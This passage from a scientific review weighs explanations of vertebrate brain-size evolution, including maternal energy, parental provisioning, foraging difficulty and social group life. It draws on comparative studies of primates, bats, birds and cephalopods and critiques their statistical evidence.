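Martin found that brain mass rose with body mass to the power 0.76 across 309 placental mammals. Basal metabolic rate rises with body mass to a power of about 0.75, so brain mass is roughly proportional to basal metabolic rate.

Martin proposed that a mammal's brain size depends on its mother's metabolic rate rather than its own. In *The Maternal Energy Hypothesis of Brain Evolution*, Martin and Isler (2010) give several reasons to doubt the simplest explanation, that an adult with a faster metabolism can support a larger brain. At a given body size, brain mass varies 25-fold across mammals, but metabolic rate varies only fourfold. Primates have larger brains than other mammals without having higher metabolic rates. Marsupials use about a third less energy at rest than placental mammals, yet the brain sizes of the two groups overlap completely.

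Her contribution has a rate and a duration, which one can write as

$$\text{adult brain} \approx r_{\text{before}} \times \text{gestation} + r_{\text{after}} \times \text{lactation} + \text{growth after weaning}$$

Each *r* is the average speed at which the brain grows, before or after birth, and the mother's energy supply limits both. Diet affects these rates because leaf-eating mammals tend to have lower metabolic rates than fruit-eating ones. A mother that eats leaves therefore has less energy to pass on each day, and her fetus's brain grows more slowly. Unless she extends gestation or nursing, her offspring has a smaller brain. Martin and Isler point out that this would also produce the correlation between large guts and small brains that Aiello and Wheeler found in 18 primates. Leaf-eaters need large guts to ferment leaves, and their mothers' slow metabolism keeps their brains small,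 so the correlation could arise without the two organs competing for energy.

Data on bats help distinguish these explanations. Fruit-eating bats have both larger guts and larger brains than insect-eating bats, whereas a trade-off would pair larger guts with smaller brains. They also tend to have higher metabolic rates, as the maternal hypothesis requires. But when Kate Jones and Ann MacLarnon tested 313 bat species in 2004, they found that brain size was related to gestation length but had almost no relation to metabolic rate. Martin and Isler suggest that hibernation, which alters both metabolism and reproduction in some bats, may have hidden the link with metabolic rate. Even so, the bat data support the hypothesis's claim about gestation length better than its claim about metabolic rate, through which diet is supposed to act.

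Early evidence strongly linked gestation length to newborn brain size. In 92 placental mammals, gestation length accounts for 84 percent of the variation in newborn brain mass and 72 percent of the variation in newborn body mass. With the other measures held constant, it correlates at 0.71 with newborn brain mass but only 0.12 with newborn body mass. A newborn primate's brain weighs about twice as much as that of another newborn mammal of the same body mass, yet the newborn primate is no smaller relative to its mother. Primate mothers therefore put more into their offspring's brains without putting less into the rest of the body.

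Elliot and Crespi (2008) proposed that the structure of the placenta affects brain growth. In some mammals the mother's blood bathes the placenta directly, which could let the fetus extract the fatty acids it needs for brain growth instead of making them itself. Later comparisons found no specific relationship between placental structure and brain growth.

### The early tests

Several early tests produced evidence against Martin's view. Precocial birds, such as ducks and chickens, hatch well developed and soon find their own food, while altricial birds, such as crows and sparrows, hatch helpless and depend on their parents for food. Precocial chicks have more developed brains at hatching, but altricial species have larger brains as adults, which is hard to explain if the mother's contribution to the egg sets the limit. Mark Pagel and Paul Harvey reported in 1988 that, in mammals, a mother's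 metabolic rate predicted neither her newborn's brain size nor the length of gestation.

Another unfavourable test used faulty data. In 1989 Brian McNab and John Eisenberg found no significant correlation between relative brain size and relative metabolic rate in 174 mammals. Isler and van Schaik later discovered that somebody had accidentally added 0.59 grams, more than the weight of a mouse's whole brain, to the brain mass of every rodent, and rodents made up about 45 percent of the species. With the error removed, the correlation was significant. Aiello and Wheeler had cited this study for their premise that large-brained mammals do not have faster metabolisms, so the error had helped to motivate the expensive tissue hypothesis.

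Martin's exponents have held up less well. He found a lower exponent in reptiles, about 0.56, and attributed it to egg-laying. He argued that the size of an egg depends on the mother's metabolism and the size of the hatchling's brain depends on the egg's metabolism, so the power 0.75 applies twice, and 0.75 × 0.75 is about 0.56. But the difference he was explaining may not exist. *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes* (van Schaik, Song and colleagues, 2023) cites exponents that allow for shared ancestry, and these are 0.59 for mammals, 0.57 for birds and 0.56 for reptiles.

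Martin and Isler's own later test did not depend on the exponents. They estimated what a mother spends on each offspring before birth:

$$\text{maternal energy investment} = \frac{\text{gestation length} \times \text{basal metabolic rate}}{\text{litter size}}$$

They then correlated this with adult brain mass, controlling for adult and newborn body mass and for ancestry. The correlation was 0.40 in 72 precocial mammals, the kind that includes monkeys, and 0.11 in 147 altricial mammals, too weak to distinguish from zero. Martin and Isler argue that the correlation is weaker in altricial mammals because much of their brain growth happens after birth, on milk, which the formula leaves out.

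### Brain growth before and after birth

Barton and Capellini (2011), in *Maternal investment, life histories, and the costs of brain growth in mammals*, devised a more precise test. If mothers supply the energy for brain growth, brain size at birth should increase with the length of gestation, and brain growth after birth should increase with the length of lactation. If large-brained mammals simply live and develop more slowly, each duration should predict brain growth both before and after birth.

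Their data covered 128 placental mammals, and the regressions of growth after birth on lactation used 96 of them. The table gives the *t* value for each duration from a phylogenetic regression that includes both durations. A *t* value is an estimate divided by its standard error, and chance alone seldom produces one above about 2 or below about −2.

| | Gestation length | Lactation length |
|---|---|---|
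| Brain size at birth | 6.14 | 0.77 |
| Brain growth after birth | −0.05 | 3.75 |

The length of pregnancy predicts brain growth only before birth, and the length of nursing predicts it only after birth. Barton and Capellini also found that mothers with higher metabolic rates had newborns with larger brains for their size, even though their pregnancies did not last longer. Martin's hypothesis predicts this if metabolism sets the speed of growth in the womb. The evidence that metabolism affects brain growth after birth was much weaker. The correlation depended on including humans, and neither the energy content of milk nor its share of fat, protein or sugar made a difference in the 48 species with data. If a mother's richer diet enlarges her offspring's brain, it probably does so during pregnancy or by letting her nurse for longer.

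Barton and Capellini interpret these results as a sign that larger brains take longer to grow, so mothers must invest for longer. Selection for a larger brain, for any reason, could have come first and lengthened gestation and nursing. The results therefore do not establish that the mother's energy limits brain growth.

### Why the young cannot fuel their own brains

Van Schaik and colleagues expanded Martin's idea into the parental provisioning hypothesis, which covers all parental investment before and after birth or hatching. This includes food from mothers, fathers and helpers, as well as carrying the young or keeping them warm, which saves the young energy. Martin had treated the mother's energy as a constraint that left little room for adaptation, but van Schaik and colleagues treat parental investment as evolving, so that a species can reach the brain size that suits it.

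They argue that parents are needed because of a bootstrapping problem. A large brain may eventually repay its energy by helping its owner find food, but only after it has grown and the animal has learned to use it. Until then the young animal must satisfy

$$E_{\text{foraged}} + E_{\text{parents}} \geq E_{\text{brain}} + E_{\text{rest of body}}$$

Suppose a juvenile can find 60 kilocalories of food a day and needs 50 for everything except its brain. It can support a brain that uses 10 kilocalories a day but not one that uses 20, even if the larger brain would help it find an extra 40 a day as an adult. If its parents provide another 10 kilocalories a day, it can support the larger brain.

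The gap between the energy a young mammal needs and the energy it can find for itself widens as brains get larger. Its brain approaches adult size well before its body does, so the brain takes a larger share of the animal's energy than an adult's would. Developing brains also use more energy per gram because they are forming and removing large numbers of synapses, and the play that helps them develop takes energy too. Juveniles are also poor foragers, and stronger adults may push them out of the best places to feed.

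Growth curves fit this view. The brain grows almost in proportion to the body while parents supply the food, and its growth slows sharply once they stop. But the timing would look much the same if brains finished growing early for some other reason and parents stopped feeding their young once the young could survive on their own.

### Birds, fathers and helpers

Birds are awkward for Martin's hypothesis, but they support the wider one if the food parents provide after hatching is counted. Michael Griesser and colleagues compared 1,176 bird species by egg mass, clutch size and the time parents spend feeding their young, according to the Max Planck Institute of Animal Behavior's *Clever birds need caring parents* (2023). Ducks lay large eggs but don't feed their chicks, while crows and parrots feed theirs in the nest and after they leave it, sometimes for months. Species whose parents invested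 more energy in the egg and in feeding had larger brains. Szymon Drobniak, who worked on the study, told Science in Poland, in *Parental involvement affects brain size in birds*, that brain size began to change only after a major change in parental care. That order would favour the view that care made larger brains possible, though inferring a sequence from living species is risky. Martin and Isler mention that living species in the group that includes dogs and bears suggest an ancestor of 10 to 50 kilograms, while fossils point to one of 1 to 5 kilograms.

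Group size, social bonds and ecological niche hardly predicted brain size once Griesser's team controlled for parental provisioning. The main exceptions were behaviours that directly affect the energy budget, such as long migrations. This could mean that cognitive demands matter little. Alternatively, van Schaik and colleagues suggest that feeding a brood may draw on the same abilities as social life and exploiting a niche. For example, a parent that remembers where food is can bring more of it back. Provisioning might then be the better predictor because researchers can measure it more precisely.

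Hardie and Cooney (2022), in *Sociality, ecology and developmental constraints predict variation in brain size across birds*, found a larger role for ecology. Across 1,886 species, altricial birds had larger brains than highly precocial ones, but how a bird forages, for instance by gleaning from leaves or catching prey in the air, also predicted brain size. Their analysis controlled for how developed chicks are at hatching but not for how long parents feed them, so it does not directly contradict Griesser's. Still, given their results, it is premature to conclude that foraging explains none of the variation in brain size once parental energy is accounted for.

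In mammals, the reliability of help seems to matter more than the number of helpers. Sandra Heldstab and colleagues compared around 480 species in 2019 and found larger brains where fathers help to raise the young, while help from other group members mattered far less. In African wild dogs, for example, fathers help more when food is scarce, but elder siblings look after themselves first and sometimes steal the prey meant for the pups, according to the University of Zurich's *Fathers Aid Development of Larger Brains*. A brain needs energy every day, so a mother who cannot count on help does better to have many small-brained young, even if some die in bad years. This may explain why help from the group usually leads to more frequent births, as Isler and van Schaik found in primates.

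Humans combine large brains with short intervals between births. In *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution*, Burkart, Cerrito and colleagues (2025) argue that a better diet alone could not have made this combination possible. A woman with a helpless infant can hardly hunt for both of them. Larger brains also slow reproduction, and a primate population whose mothers raise their young without help could no longer replace itself once brains exceeded an estimated 665 cubic centimetres. The brains of female gorillas average 434 cubic centimetres, and those of women 1,213. If the estimate is right, richer food could have supported brains of human size only in groups that also shared food and childcare.

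### Newborn size and body temperature across vertebrates

*Parental investment and body temperature explain encephalization in vertebrates* (Song, Griesser and van Schaik, 2025) is the broadest test of this view, comparing whole classes of animals. Birds and mammals have brains about ten times as heavy as those of cold-blooded vertebrates of the same body size. Warm blood cannot fully explain this difference, because sharks and rays, most of which are cold-blooded, have relative brain sizes similar to those of precocial birds.

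The first analysis covered 2,580 species and used the size of newborns or hatchlings to measure how much parents invest before birth or hatching. Producing a few large young is worthwhile only if they are likely to survive, so Song and colleagues first checked whether species that protect or nourish their eggs have larger newborns. This was true of sharks and rays, ray-finned fishes and amphibians, but not reptiles. They then regressed adult brain mass on newborn mass within each class, controlling for adult body mass and ancestry. All variables were in standard deviations, so a slope of 0.34 means that a newborn mass one standard deviation higher goes with an adult brain mass 0.34 standard deviations higher.

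| Class | Slope of brain mass on newborn mass | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.34 | 0.28 to 0.40 |
| Mammals | 0.29 | 0.25 to 0.33 |
| Sharks, rays and relatives | 0.18 | 0.08 to 0.29 |
| Lampreys | 0.16 | −0.24 to 0.53 |
| Reptiles | 0.08 | −0.003 to 0.17 |
| Amphibians | 0.06 | −0.05 to 0.16 |
| Ray-finned fishes | 0.01 | −0.04 to 0.07 |

Only the first three slopes are clearly above zero. Hagfishes and coelacanths fit the hypothesis even less well, because they have small brains even though their young are remarkably large at hatching. Song and colleagues attribute these exceptions to cold. As an animal cools, its body uses much less energy but its brain uses only a little less, so the brain uses a growing share of the animal's energy. Brains also work less well when their temperature fluctuates.

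They tested this on the 1,059 species with body temperatures, in one model for all vertebrates. Leaving out the intercept, it is

$$B = 0.648\,M + 0.228\,N + 0.187\,T + 0.109\,(N \times T)$$

where *B*, *M* and *N* stand for the logarithms of brain, adult body and newborn mass, and *T* for body temperature. Warmer species and species with larger newborns both have larger brains. The last term is the interaction, and it makes the slope for newborn mass depend on temperature, as 0.228 + 0.109*T*. One standard deviation above the average temperature the slope is 0.337, and one standard deviation below it is 0.119. Large newborns therefore go with large brains almost three times as strongly in the warmer animals.

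Body temperature and brain size were positively related in every vertebrate class, but the relationship was statistically significant only in birds, mammals, and sharks and rays. The Max Planck Institute of Animal Behavior's *Large brains require warm bodies and big offspring* (2025) therefore overstates the result when it claims a significant influence in all vertebrate groups. For fishes, Song and colleagues had to use water temperature, although some sharks and rays can be up to 20 °C warmer than the surrounding sea. Much of the overall effect comes from the difference between warm-blooded and cold-blooded classes, which also differ in many ways besides temperature.

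Warm animals also have faster metabolisms, so temperature might only have been a proxy for metabolic rate. To check, Song and colleagues compared ten path models in 177 birds and 240 mammals. In the best-supported models, body temperature and newborn size had direct effects on brain size, but basal metabolic rate did not. Powell and colleagues' objection to path analysis applies here too, since the method can only choose among causal diagrams that the researchers have drawn. Metabolic rate could also still have an indirect effect, if a mother's metabolism influences the size of her newborn and this in turn affects the size of its adult brain.

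### Whether diet acts through mothers

Song and colleagues make a good case that energy supply limits brain size across vertebrate classes. Octopuses, which grow large brains without any parental feeding after hatching, are harder to explain this way. The study provides much less evidence about fruit and leaves, because it did not include diet as a variable. For lack of data, it also left out feeding after birth, which matters a great deal in monkeys. Body temperature varies little among mammals other than hibernators, and humans are no warmer than other primates, so it is unlikely to explain why a spider monkey's brain is twice the size of a howler's.

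If fruit leads to larger brains through mothers, it must give them more energy, they must put that energy into larger newborns or longer nursing, and the extra investment must produce larger brains. The last step has the best support. The evidence for the earlier steps is the correlation between diet quality and metabolic rate in 29 primate species, and Barton and Capellini's finding that a mother's metabolic rate predicts her newborn's brain size. A direct test would add newborn size, gestation and lactation to a regression of primate brain size on diet. If diet affects brain size mainly through mothers, the coefficient for fruit should shrink towards zero.

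Even that result would not rule out the cognitive explanation. A spider monkey mother has to find fruit before she can turn it into milk. If a better memory helps her find it, selection for foraging ability would also lead to greater maternal investment.

### More food or more to learn

Long parental feeding also gives the young time to learn. Many animals can recognise and handle ordinary foods by about the age of weaning, but they learn to get hidden foods and use tools much later. Perhaps species with difficult diets need both a large brain and a long time to learn, and parents keep feeding their young because the young cannot yet feed themselves. Cognitive demand would then partly explain the correlation between provisioning and brain size.

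Barton and Capellini's data give this idea little support in mammals. If learning time were the main factor, larger-brained species should have a longer juvenile period between weaning and sexual maturity. They tended to, but the relationship was not significant, and it weakened when the model included the length of gestation and lactation. But young mammals also learn while nursing, so the length of lactation cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

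Burkart and colleagues examine a related claim about humans, that babies are born early so that their brains can start learning sooner. If earlier experience helped, we might expect premature babies who survive in good health to benefit. In a Danish study of 1.2 million children, those born earlier had lower school grades at 15 or 16, and among the 227,403 males with test results, earlier birth was also associated with lower IQ at 18. The differences remained after adjustment for many medical and family factors. This is good evidence against a benefit from leaving the womb early, but the study did not measure the value of several more years of being fed.

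Birds offer a clearer sign that learning matters. In altricial species the brain has finished growing by the time the chick leaves the nest, yet parents may go on feeding it for weeks or months. Food supplied that late cannot fuel brain growth, but it can help meet the brain's high energy needs while the young bird practises finding food.

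## The view that finding food selects for intelligence

The foraging cognition hypothesis holds that the difficulty of finding or extracting food selected for larger brains. Many researchers call this the ecological intelligence hypothesis.

### Milton's argument

Milton (1981), in *Distribution Patterns of Tropical Plant Foods as an Evolutionary Stimulus*, made this argument about tropical forests, and she later repeated it in Scientific American. In her account, a plant-eating animal can either evolve a gut that copes with mature leaves, which are poor food but grow everywhere, or keep a simpler gut and eat only the best items, such as ripe fruit, which are rare. A tropical forest contains hundreds of tree species, so two trees of the same species often stand far apart, and each bears fruit for only part of the year. Fruit also contains little protein, so a fruit-eater has to find other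 foods.

The next step concerns predictability. Trees stay where they are, and their fruiting follows a pattern. An animal that remembers where the trees are and when they ripen can go straight to them instead of searching at random. The energy this saves on each trip is

$$\text{saving} = k \times (d_{\text{search}} - d_{\text{direct}})$$

where *k* is the energy used per kilometre, *d*<sub>search</sub> is the distance an animal covers if it knows nothing, and *d*<sub>direct</sub> is the distance it covers if it knows where to go. For mature leaves both distances are short, so memory saves almost nothing. If fruit appeared in random places at random times, memory would not shorten the trip, and again there would be no saving. The saving is large only when food is scarce but predictable. Selection then favours a better memory if the savings outweigh the burden of the extra brain tissue. Milton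 added that a group living in the same area for generations can pass this knowledge on to close kin.

In this formula, a longer search favours a larger brain. The formula does not include the calories in the fruit, but they matter indirectly, since no animal should walk far for a poor meal.

### How hard ripe fruit is to find

For decades, few researchers checked how scarce and predictable the food was. Janmaat, Boesch and colleagues did so in *The spatio-temporal complexity of chimpanzee food*, using monthly records of individual trees in three African forests, with some records covering 20 years. More than half the trees in each forest belonged to species that chimpanzees eat. Few had ripe fruit at any given time: 3.4 percent of observations at Kanyawara in Uganda, 8.6 percent at Taï in Côte d'Ivoire and 10.9 percent at Loango in Gabon.

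At Kanyawara, research assistants walked 395 kilometres of forest trail over 76 months. They passed a food tree with some ripe fruit every 97 metres on average, but only every 1,730 metres in the worst month. They passed a large tree with at least half its crown full of ripe fruit only once every 21 kilometres, with nearly 8,000 other mature trees in between. These distances probably overstate the problem for a chimpanzee, which can also use sight and smell to find trees away from the trail. Still, remembering where a good tree is could save a chimpanzee a lot of walking, especially when fruit is scarce.

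Fruiting was only partly predictable. *Sacoglottis gabonensis* at Taï usually fruited in September, but it peaked in April in 2009 and in February in 2010. Over 132 months at Kanyawara, one fig tree had ripe fruit in 28 months and another of the same species in only 4. A chimpanzee would therefore do better to remember how each tree had fruited in the past than to rely on the time of year. It could also take fruit on one tree as a clue that others of the same species had fruit, because they often fruited together.

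Young leaves are less predictable than Milton's contrast between fruit and leaves suggests. They were also available only some of the time, and at Taï and Loango, trees of the same species were less synchronised in producing young leaves than in producing fruit. Finding young leaves in one tree was therefore a poorer guide to whether the next tree of that species had them. Ripe fruit was still the rarest food recorded, but it contrasts most sharply with mature leaves, and many folivores, including howlers, prefer young ones.

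### Early starts for figs

Wild chimpanzees act on knowledge of this kind. In a 2014 study, Karline Janmaat and colleagues followed five adult females at Taï for 275 full days during three periods when fruit was scarce. They recorded where each female slept and where she ate breakfast. The females left their nests earlier, often before sunrise, when they were heading for fruits such as figs, which attract many competitors and are soon gone. They also tended to build their nests in the direction of the next morning's tree.

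*What animals do not do or fail to find* adds that the females left early for figs only when the tree was far away, and reached it at about the same time as they reached nearby figs. An animal that was just restless in fig season would leave early whatever the distance. The females seem to have known before they set out what they would eat and how long the trip would take.

This is good evidence that chimpanzees plan, but it comes from five animals of a species that already has a large brain. It shows one way they use that brain, which may not be why the brain grew. *The early chimp gets the fig*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology, even presented the result in terms of the energy view, as an example of how apes "acquire extra energy needed to maintain large, costly brains".

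The hypothesis also requires that better foragers leave more offspring. Dunbar and Shultz knew of only one study that had tested this directly, Stuart Altmann's work on baboons. Females whose diets as yearlings came closest to the best mix of energy and protein lived longer and had more young. The study included only six females and measured what they ate rather than the mental abilities they used to find it.

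### Food that is hard to open

Sue Taylor Parker and Kathleen Gibson proposed a variant of this view in 1977 to explain the intelligence of capuchin monkeys and great apes. Food inside a shell, under bark or in the soil may be easy to locate but hard to get. The animal has to realise that there is something to eat inside and then crack, peel, dig or probe for it, sometimes with a tool. This skill, known as extractive foraging, lets an animal eat food that its competitors have to leave.

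Extraction can involve planning too. According to *Planning abilities of wild chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes troglodytes) in tool-using contexts*, chimpanzees seem to gather tools for a particular termite nest they mean to visit, rather than carrying tools around in case they find one. A termite-fishing session lasts only about six minutes on average, so even a small gain in efficiency may matter.

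In *Manipulation complexity in primates coevolved with brain size and terrestriality*, Heldstab, Kosonen and colleagues (2016) tested whether primates with more skilled hands have larger brains. They watched 36 primate species eating in zoos and sorted 962 bouts of food handling into eight categories, according to whether the animal used one hand or two, moved its fingers together or separately, and handled one object or two. The categories could be ranked by difficulty, since species that managed a difficult one could nearly always manage the easier ones. Each species' score was the average of the highest rank it reached in each bout.

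Species that use tools in the wild scored 0.92 steps higher than others (*P* = 0.020). Extractive foragers scored 0.52 steps higher, just short of the usual threshold for significance (*P* = 0.056). Brain size was a stronger predictor. In the best-fitting model, a species with a brain twice as large as another's would score about 0.9 steps higher if both had the same body mass and both lived on the ground or both in trees.

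Diet quality, which Heldstab and colleagues rated from the fibre content of each food, did not predict the handling score. This helps the cognitive view because handling skill was not just a stand-in for diet quality. However, the scores measure what the animals could do, not what their natural diet demanded. In one zoo, every species received similar pieces of chopped fruit, yet the highest step reached ranged from one to six. Brains that grew large for another reason might also make more complex handling possible, which would produce the same correlation.

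The team also observed people eating in a University of Zurich cafeteria. The diners scored 5.40, above the 4.98 predicted for a primate with a human-sized brain. Heldstab and colleagues take this as evidence against a purely social explanation of the human brain, under which humans should have less manual skill than predicted for their brain size.

Dunbar and Shultz object that most primate species show no inventive foraging and a few show a great deal. They argue that such a difference cannot explain why brain size varies by degrees across the whole order. The objection is serious for tool use but weaker against Milton's version, because every fruit-eater has to find fruit, and Heldstab's team did find differences of degree in handling skill.

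Skill also takes time to develop. Heldstab, Isler and colleagues found in *When ontogeny recapitulates phylogeny* (2020) that young primates of 36 species acquire these manipulative skills in the same order, and that larger-brained species reach adult levels later. They conclude that complex foraging can evolve only in animals that develop slowly and are likely to survive long enough to use what they learn.

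### From intelligence to particular abilities

In 2017 Alexandra Rosati, who studies primate cognition, restated the hypothesis in terms of particular mental abilities instead of general intelligence. An animal that depends on scattered food needs spatial memory to return to it. It must also choose between immediate and delayed rewards, such as eating the poor fruit at hand or travelling to a better tree. It also needs inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an action that is habitual or tempting but no longer useful. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals*, a review that draws on Rosati's work, gives the examples of leaving a patch that has stopped yielding food and trying new ways to get it. Naming the abilities made the hypothesis easier to test, because experimenters can measure them in living animals instead of using brain size as a proxy.

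The largest such test had already appeared in 2014. In *The Evolution of Self-Control*, MacLean, Hare and colleagues gave two tasks to 567 animals of 36 species, mostly mammals and birds kept at many sites. In one task, an animal repeatedly found food in container A, then watched the experimenter put food in A and move it to container B. It passed if it searched B first. In the other, the animal learned to take food from the side of an opaque cylinder. The experimenter then replaced the cylinder with a transparent one, and the animal passed a trial if it still went to the side instead of bumping into the wall in front of the food.

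Among primates, absolute brain volume explained 55 to 68 percent of the differences in self-control between species, depending on the measure. Relative brain size explained 18 to 30 percent, and across all species it explained 3 percent of the variation in the combined score. This is a problem for the hypothesis, because frugivores stand out in relative brain size. If self-control depends mainly on absolute size, a monkey whose brain is large only relative to its body may gain little self-control from it.

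Dietary breadth, the number of categories of food a species eats, strongly predicted self-control in primates. The share of fruit in the diet and the size of the social group did not. Breadth and brain volume together explained 80 percent of the variation in self-control, and breadth had the larger independent effect, but the model that included both covered only about 14 species.

MacLean and colleagues recognized that a broad diet might affect self-control by supplying energy, since an animal that can eat many things is less likely to run short of fuel for a large brain. But in that case dietary breadth should predict self-control mainly through brain volume, and it still predicted self-control after they accounted for volume. They concluded that a broad diet probably both helps fuel large brains and selects for cognition. This conclusion is reasonable, although total volume is a crude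 measure of a brain, and animals with more self-control might also be better at adding new foods to their diet.

Critics have asked what the two tasks measure, and *The comparative science of “self-control”* disputes that they reveal how self-control evolved. An animal must suppress a movement to avoid reaching straight for visible food. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* distinguishes this from turning down a small reward now for a larger one later, which is more like choosing between a poor tree nearby and a good one farther away. *Intra- and interspecific variation in self-control capacities of parrots* tested birds on delayed rewards and found that African grey parrots, which eat many kinds of food, outperformed macaws with more specialised diets. This result did not fit the idea that species whose food takes time to extract should be better at waiting.

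Later results for birds do not fit the 2014 pattern well. Isaksson, Urhan and Brodin (2018), in *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird*, found that great tits passed 80 percent of cylinder trials, almost as many as crows and apes, with brains 0.1 percent the volume of a chimpanzee's. Pheasants that did poorly on this type of task had broader diets, the reverse of the result across primates. *Self-control has a social role in primates* reanalysed the container task and found that only monkeys and apes scored above chance. The comparison included only three bird species and one rodent, so it could easily have missed self-control in those groups. Dietary breadth is therefore a promising but unproven explanation, and only within primates.

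### Large brains in solitary animals

Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish let researchers study ecology largely apart from social life, because most live alone, many eat their own kind, and they give their young little or no care. In *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* (July 2026), Basava, Bendixen and colleagues compared the 79 species with usable brain measurements. They registered their predictions in advance and controlled for body size and ancestry. The table gives the estimated effects in standard deviations of log brain volume. For comparison, the effect of body size was about 0.75.

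| Variable | Effect on brain size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Living on or near the seafloor, not in open water | 0.58 | 0.08 to 1.07 |
| Minimum depth | −0.17 | −0.28 to −0.04 |
| Maximum depth | −0.10 | −0.26 to 0.04 |
| Living in groups, not alone | −0.26 | −0.60 to 0.17 |

Species that live on the seafloor or in shallow water had larger brains, but those that live in groups did not, so large brains can evolve without a complex social life. The researchers write that their data cannot show cause and effect, so the paper's title goes further than they do. Species that already had larger brains might have been the ones able to move into richer habitats.

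The habitat variables are also ambiguous, because Basava and colleagues describe shallow and seafloor habitats as both "calorie-rich" and complex. Shallow water gets more sunlight, which supports more food, so depth looks more like a measure of calories than of difficulty. Seafloor habitat is a more plausible measure of difficulty, because the seafloor has a greater variety of species to catch or avoid, but it also offers more food than open water. The team considered depth range as another possible sign of complexity, but species with wider ranges had, if anything, smaller brains, perhaps because the species with the widest ranges also go deepest. Counts of prey and predator types might have helped, but the team's counts had too many gaps to be reliable.

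The theory also combines energy supply and cognitive demand. Basava's team took their predictions from a mathematical model in which larger brains need more energy but hold more knowledge, which helps an animal survive and breed. Brain size rises with the benefit of knowledge, which depends partly on how many calories the environment offers. In the model, a rich habitat favours larger brains both because it can feed them and because learning is more beneficial there. The cephalopod results support that combination, but they can't show what effect difficulty would have without the calories. The team accepts that showing this would take finer measures of each.

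### Difficulty inferred from diet

The same problem affects most of the evidence for the foraging cognition hypothesis, because researchers usually infer how hard a food is to obtain from its type instead of measuring it. Milton tested her idea by comparing brain sizes in primates that eat "higher-quality, more widely dispersed foods" with those in primates that eat poorer, more evenly spread ones. The results matched her prediction, but the same prediction follows from the energy view. MacLean and colleagues used the share of fruit in the diet as an index of complexity. To check their energy-based rating of diet quality, Heldstab's team also sorted primates by whether their food needed complex handling, with fruit- and insect-eaters in one group and leaf- and gum-eaters in the other. They got much the same results, because the foods that need more handling are also more nutritious.

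A better test would measure both properties for each species and put them in one regression:

$$\log(\text{brain}) = a + b\,\log(\text{body}) + c_1\,\text{Energy} + c_2\,\text{Difficulty} + e$$

The energy view predicts a positive *c*<sub>1</sub> and the cognitive view a positive *c*<sub>2</sub>. If the two measures have a correlation of *r* across species, the variance of each estimate grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *r*²). At *r* = 0.9 that factor is 5.3, so researchers would need about five times as many species for the same precision. Using a single label such as "frugivore" for both measures is the extreme case, where *r* equals 1. The most useful species would be those whose food is rich but easy to get, or poor but hard to get.

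Any measure of how hard food is to find also depends on what counts as a meal. At Kanyawara, the distance to the next ripe fruit was 97 metres if any fruiting food tree counted, but 21 kilometres if only a large, full crown did. The nearer tree might be enough for a small monkey but not for a party of chimpanzees, so finding food in the same forest can be easy for one frugivore and hard for another.

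## The view that energy sets a limit while another pressure drives growth

Many researchers no longer choose between the energy and cognitive explanations. They hold that energy supply limits how large a brain can grow, and that some other pressure favors a larger brain. They disagree about what that pressure is and whether it is related to food.

### Groups as the reason, fruit as the means

According to Robin Dunbar's social brain hypothesis, group life is the pressure that drives brain growth. Dunbar and Shultz argued in 2017 that monkeys and apes live in groups mainly for protection from predators, and that a larger brain lets them meet the mental demands of holding a group together. On this account, living in a group solves an ecological problem, as clever foraging would.

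The second step depends on the kind of group. An antelope herd breaks up as soon as some animals want to feed and others want to rest. A monkey troop stays together for years, so its members must sometimes stop eating when others move on, and must avoid fights that would drive companions away. Crowding also stresses females, which lowers their fertility. They protect themselves by grooming a few allies, and each must keep track of who supports whom, including animals out of sight. Dunbar and Shultz argue that these demands grow with group size.

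In *Four errors and a fallacy* (2023), Dunbar and Shultz argued that diet always limits brain size, though they accepted that a fruit diet could also select for a larger brain or result from one. If the benefit of a large brain disappeared, selection would shrink the brain to save energy. They believe this happened several times in hoofed mammals and carnivores but very rarely in primates.

Time can be a constraint too. Black-and-white colobus monkeys spend so long resting while leaves ferment in their stomachs that they have too little time to groom a large group. Models that Dunbar and Shultz cited in 2017 suggest that switching towards fruit would give them enough time to live in groups as large as those of the red colobus, a close relative that has made the switch. If so, part of the correlation between fruit and brain size could arise because eating fruit leaves more time for grooming.

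### Dunbar's 31 pairs of species

In *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, published in July 2026, Dunbar returned to the old idea that body size changes first and brain size catches up over millions of years. In 1999, Deaner and Nunn had found no sign of such a lag. Dunbar reanalysed their 31 pairs of living species using newer dates for when each pair split.

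For each pair, Dunbar regressed the difference in log brain mass on the difference in log body mass. The residuals, which are the part of the brain difference that body size does not explain, rose with the time since the split. Dunbar concludes that bodies grew first and that the brains of monkeys and apes then grew past the size expected for their bodies. A larger body would have helped to supply the energy, because doubling an animal's mass raises its resting energy use by only 68 percent.

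Dunbar then compared the residuals with differences in the share of fruit in the diet. The correlation was 0.415, with a one-tailed *p* value of 0.022, so species with larger brains for their bodies tended to eat more fruit. He thought these lineages met the energy needs of a larger brain by eating more fruit, while lineages in which only the body grew larger did not need to change their diet.

This is weak support. A correlation of 0.415 accounts for 17 percent of the variation, and the degrees of freedom imply that only 24 of the 31 pairs entered the test. A one-tailed test considers only the predicted direction, which halves the *p* value. The two-tailed value would be about 0.044, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. A more direct test of Dunbar's interpretation compares fruit-eating between pairs with positive brain residuals and pairs with negative ones. The difference was not significant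 (one-tailed *p* = 0.151) until Dunbar excluded lemurs and their relatives, many of which eat insects. Even then the two-tailed value would be about 0.058.

The sample was small partly because Dunbar used only brains and bodies measured in the same specimens. He did so because body mass can vary by up to half between populations of one species. His strongest figures for the lag are less convincing, because his method made a tight fit almost inevitable. He sorted the pairs into five clusters by their distance from a line and fitted a separate line to each cluster of more than one pair. The average correlation was 0.93, compared with 0.445 without the clusters.

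Differences in group size correlated more strongly with the brain residuals, at 0.612. In a path analysis of brain size, body size and group size, the only significant route ran from group size to brain size to body size. But the analysis did not include diet, so it could not show whether a fruit diet followed from brain growth or caused it. Dunbar took the order of those two from earlier path analyses, which are open to the objection that Powell and colleagues raised. He also accepts that edible fruit is more thinly spread than leaves, so a fruit-eater has to travel farther each day. If so, getting the extra energy was itself a harder task.

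### The charge that rival studies tested constraints

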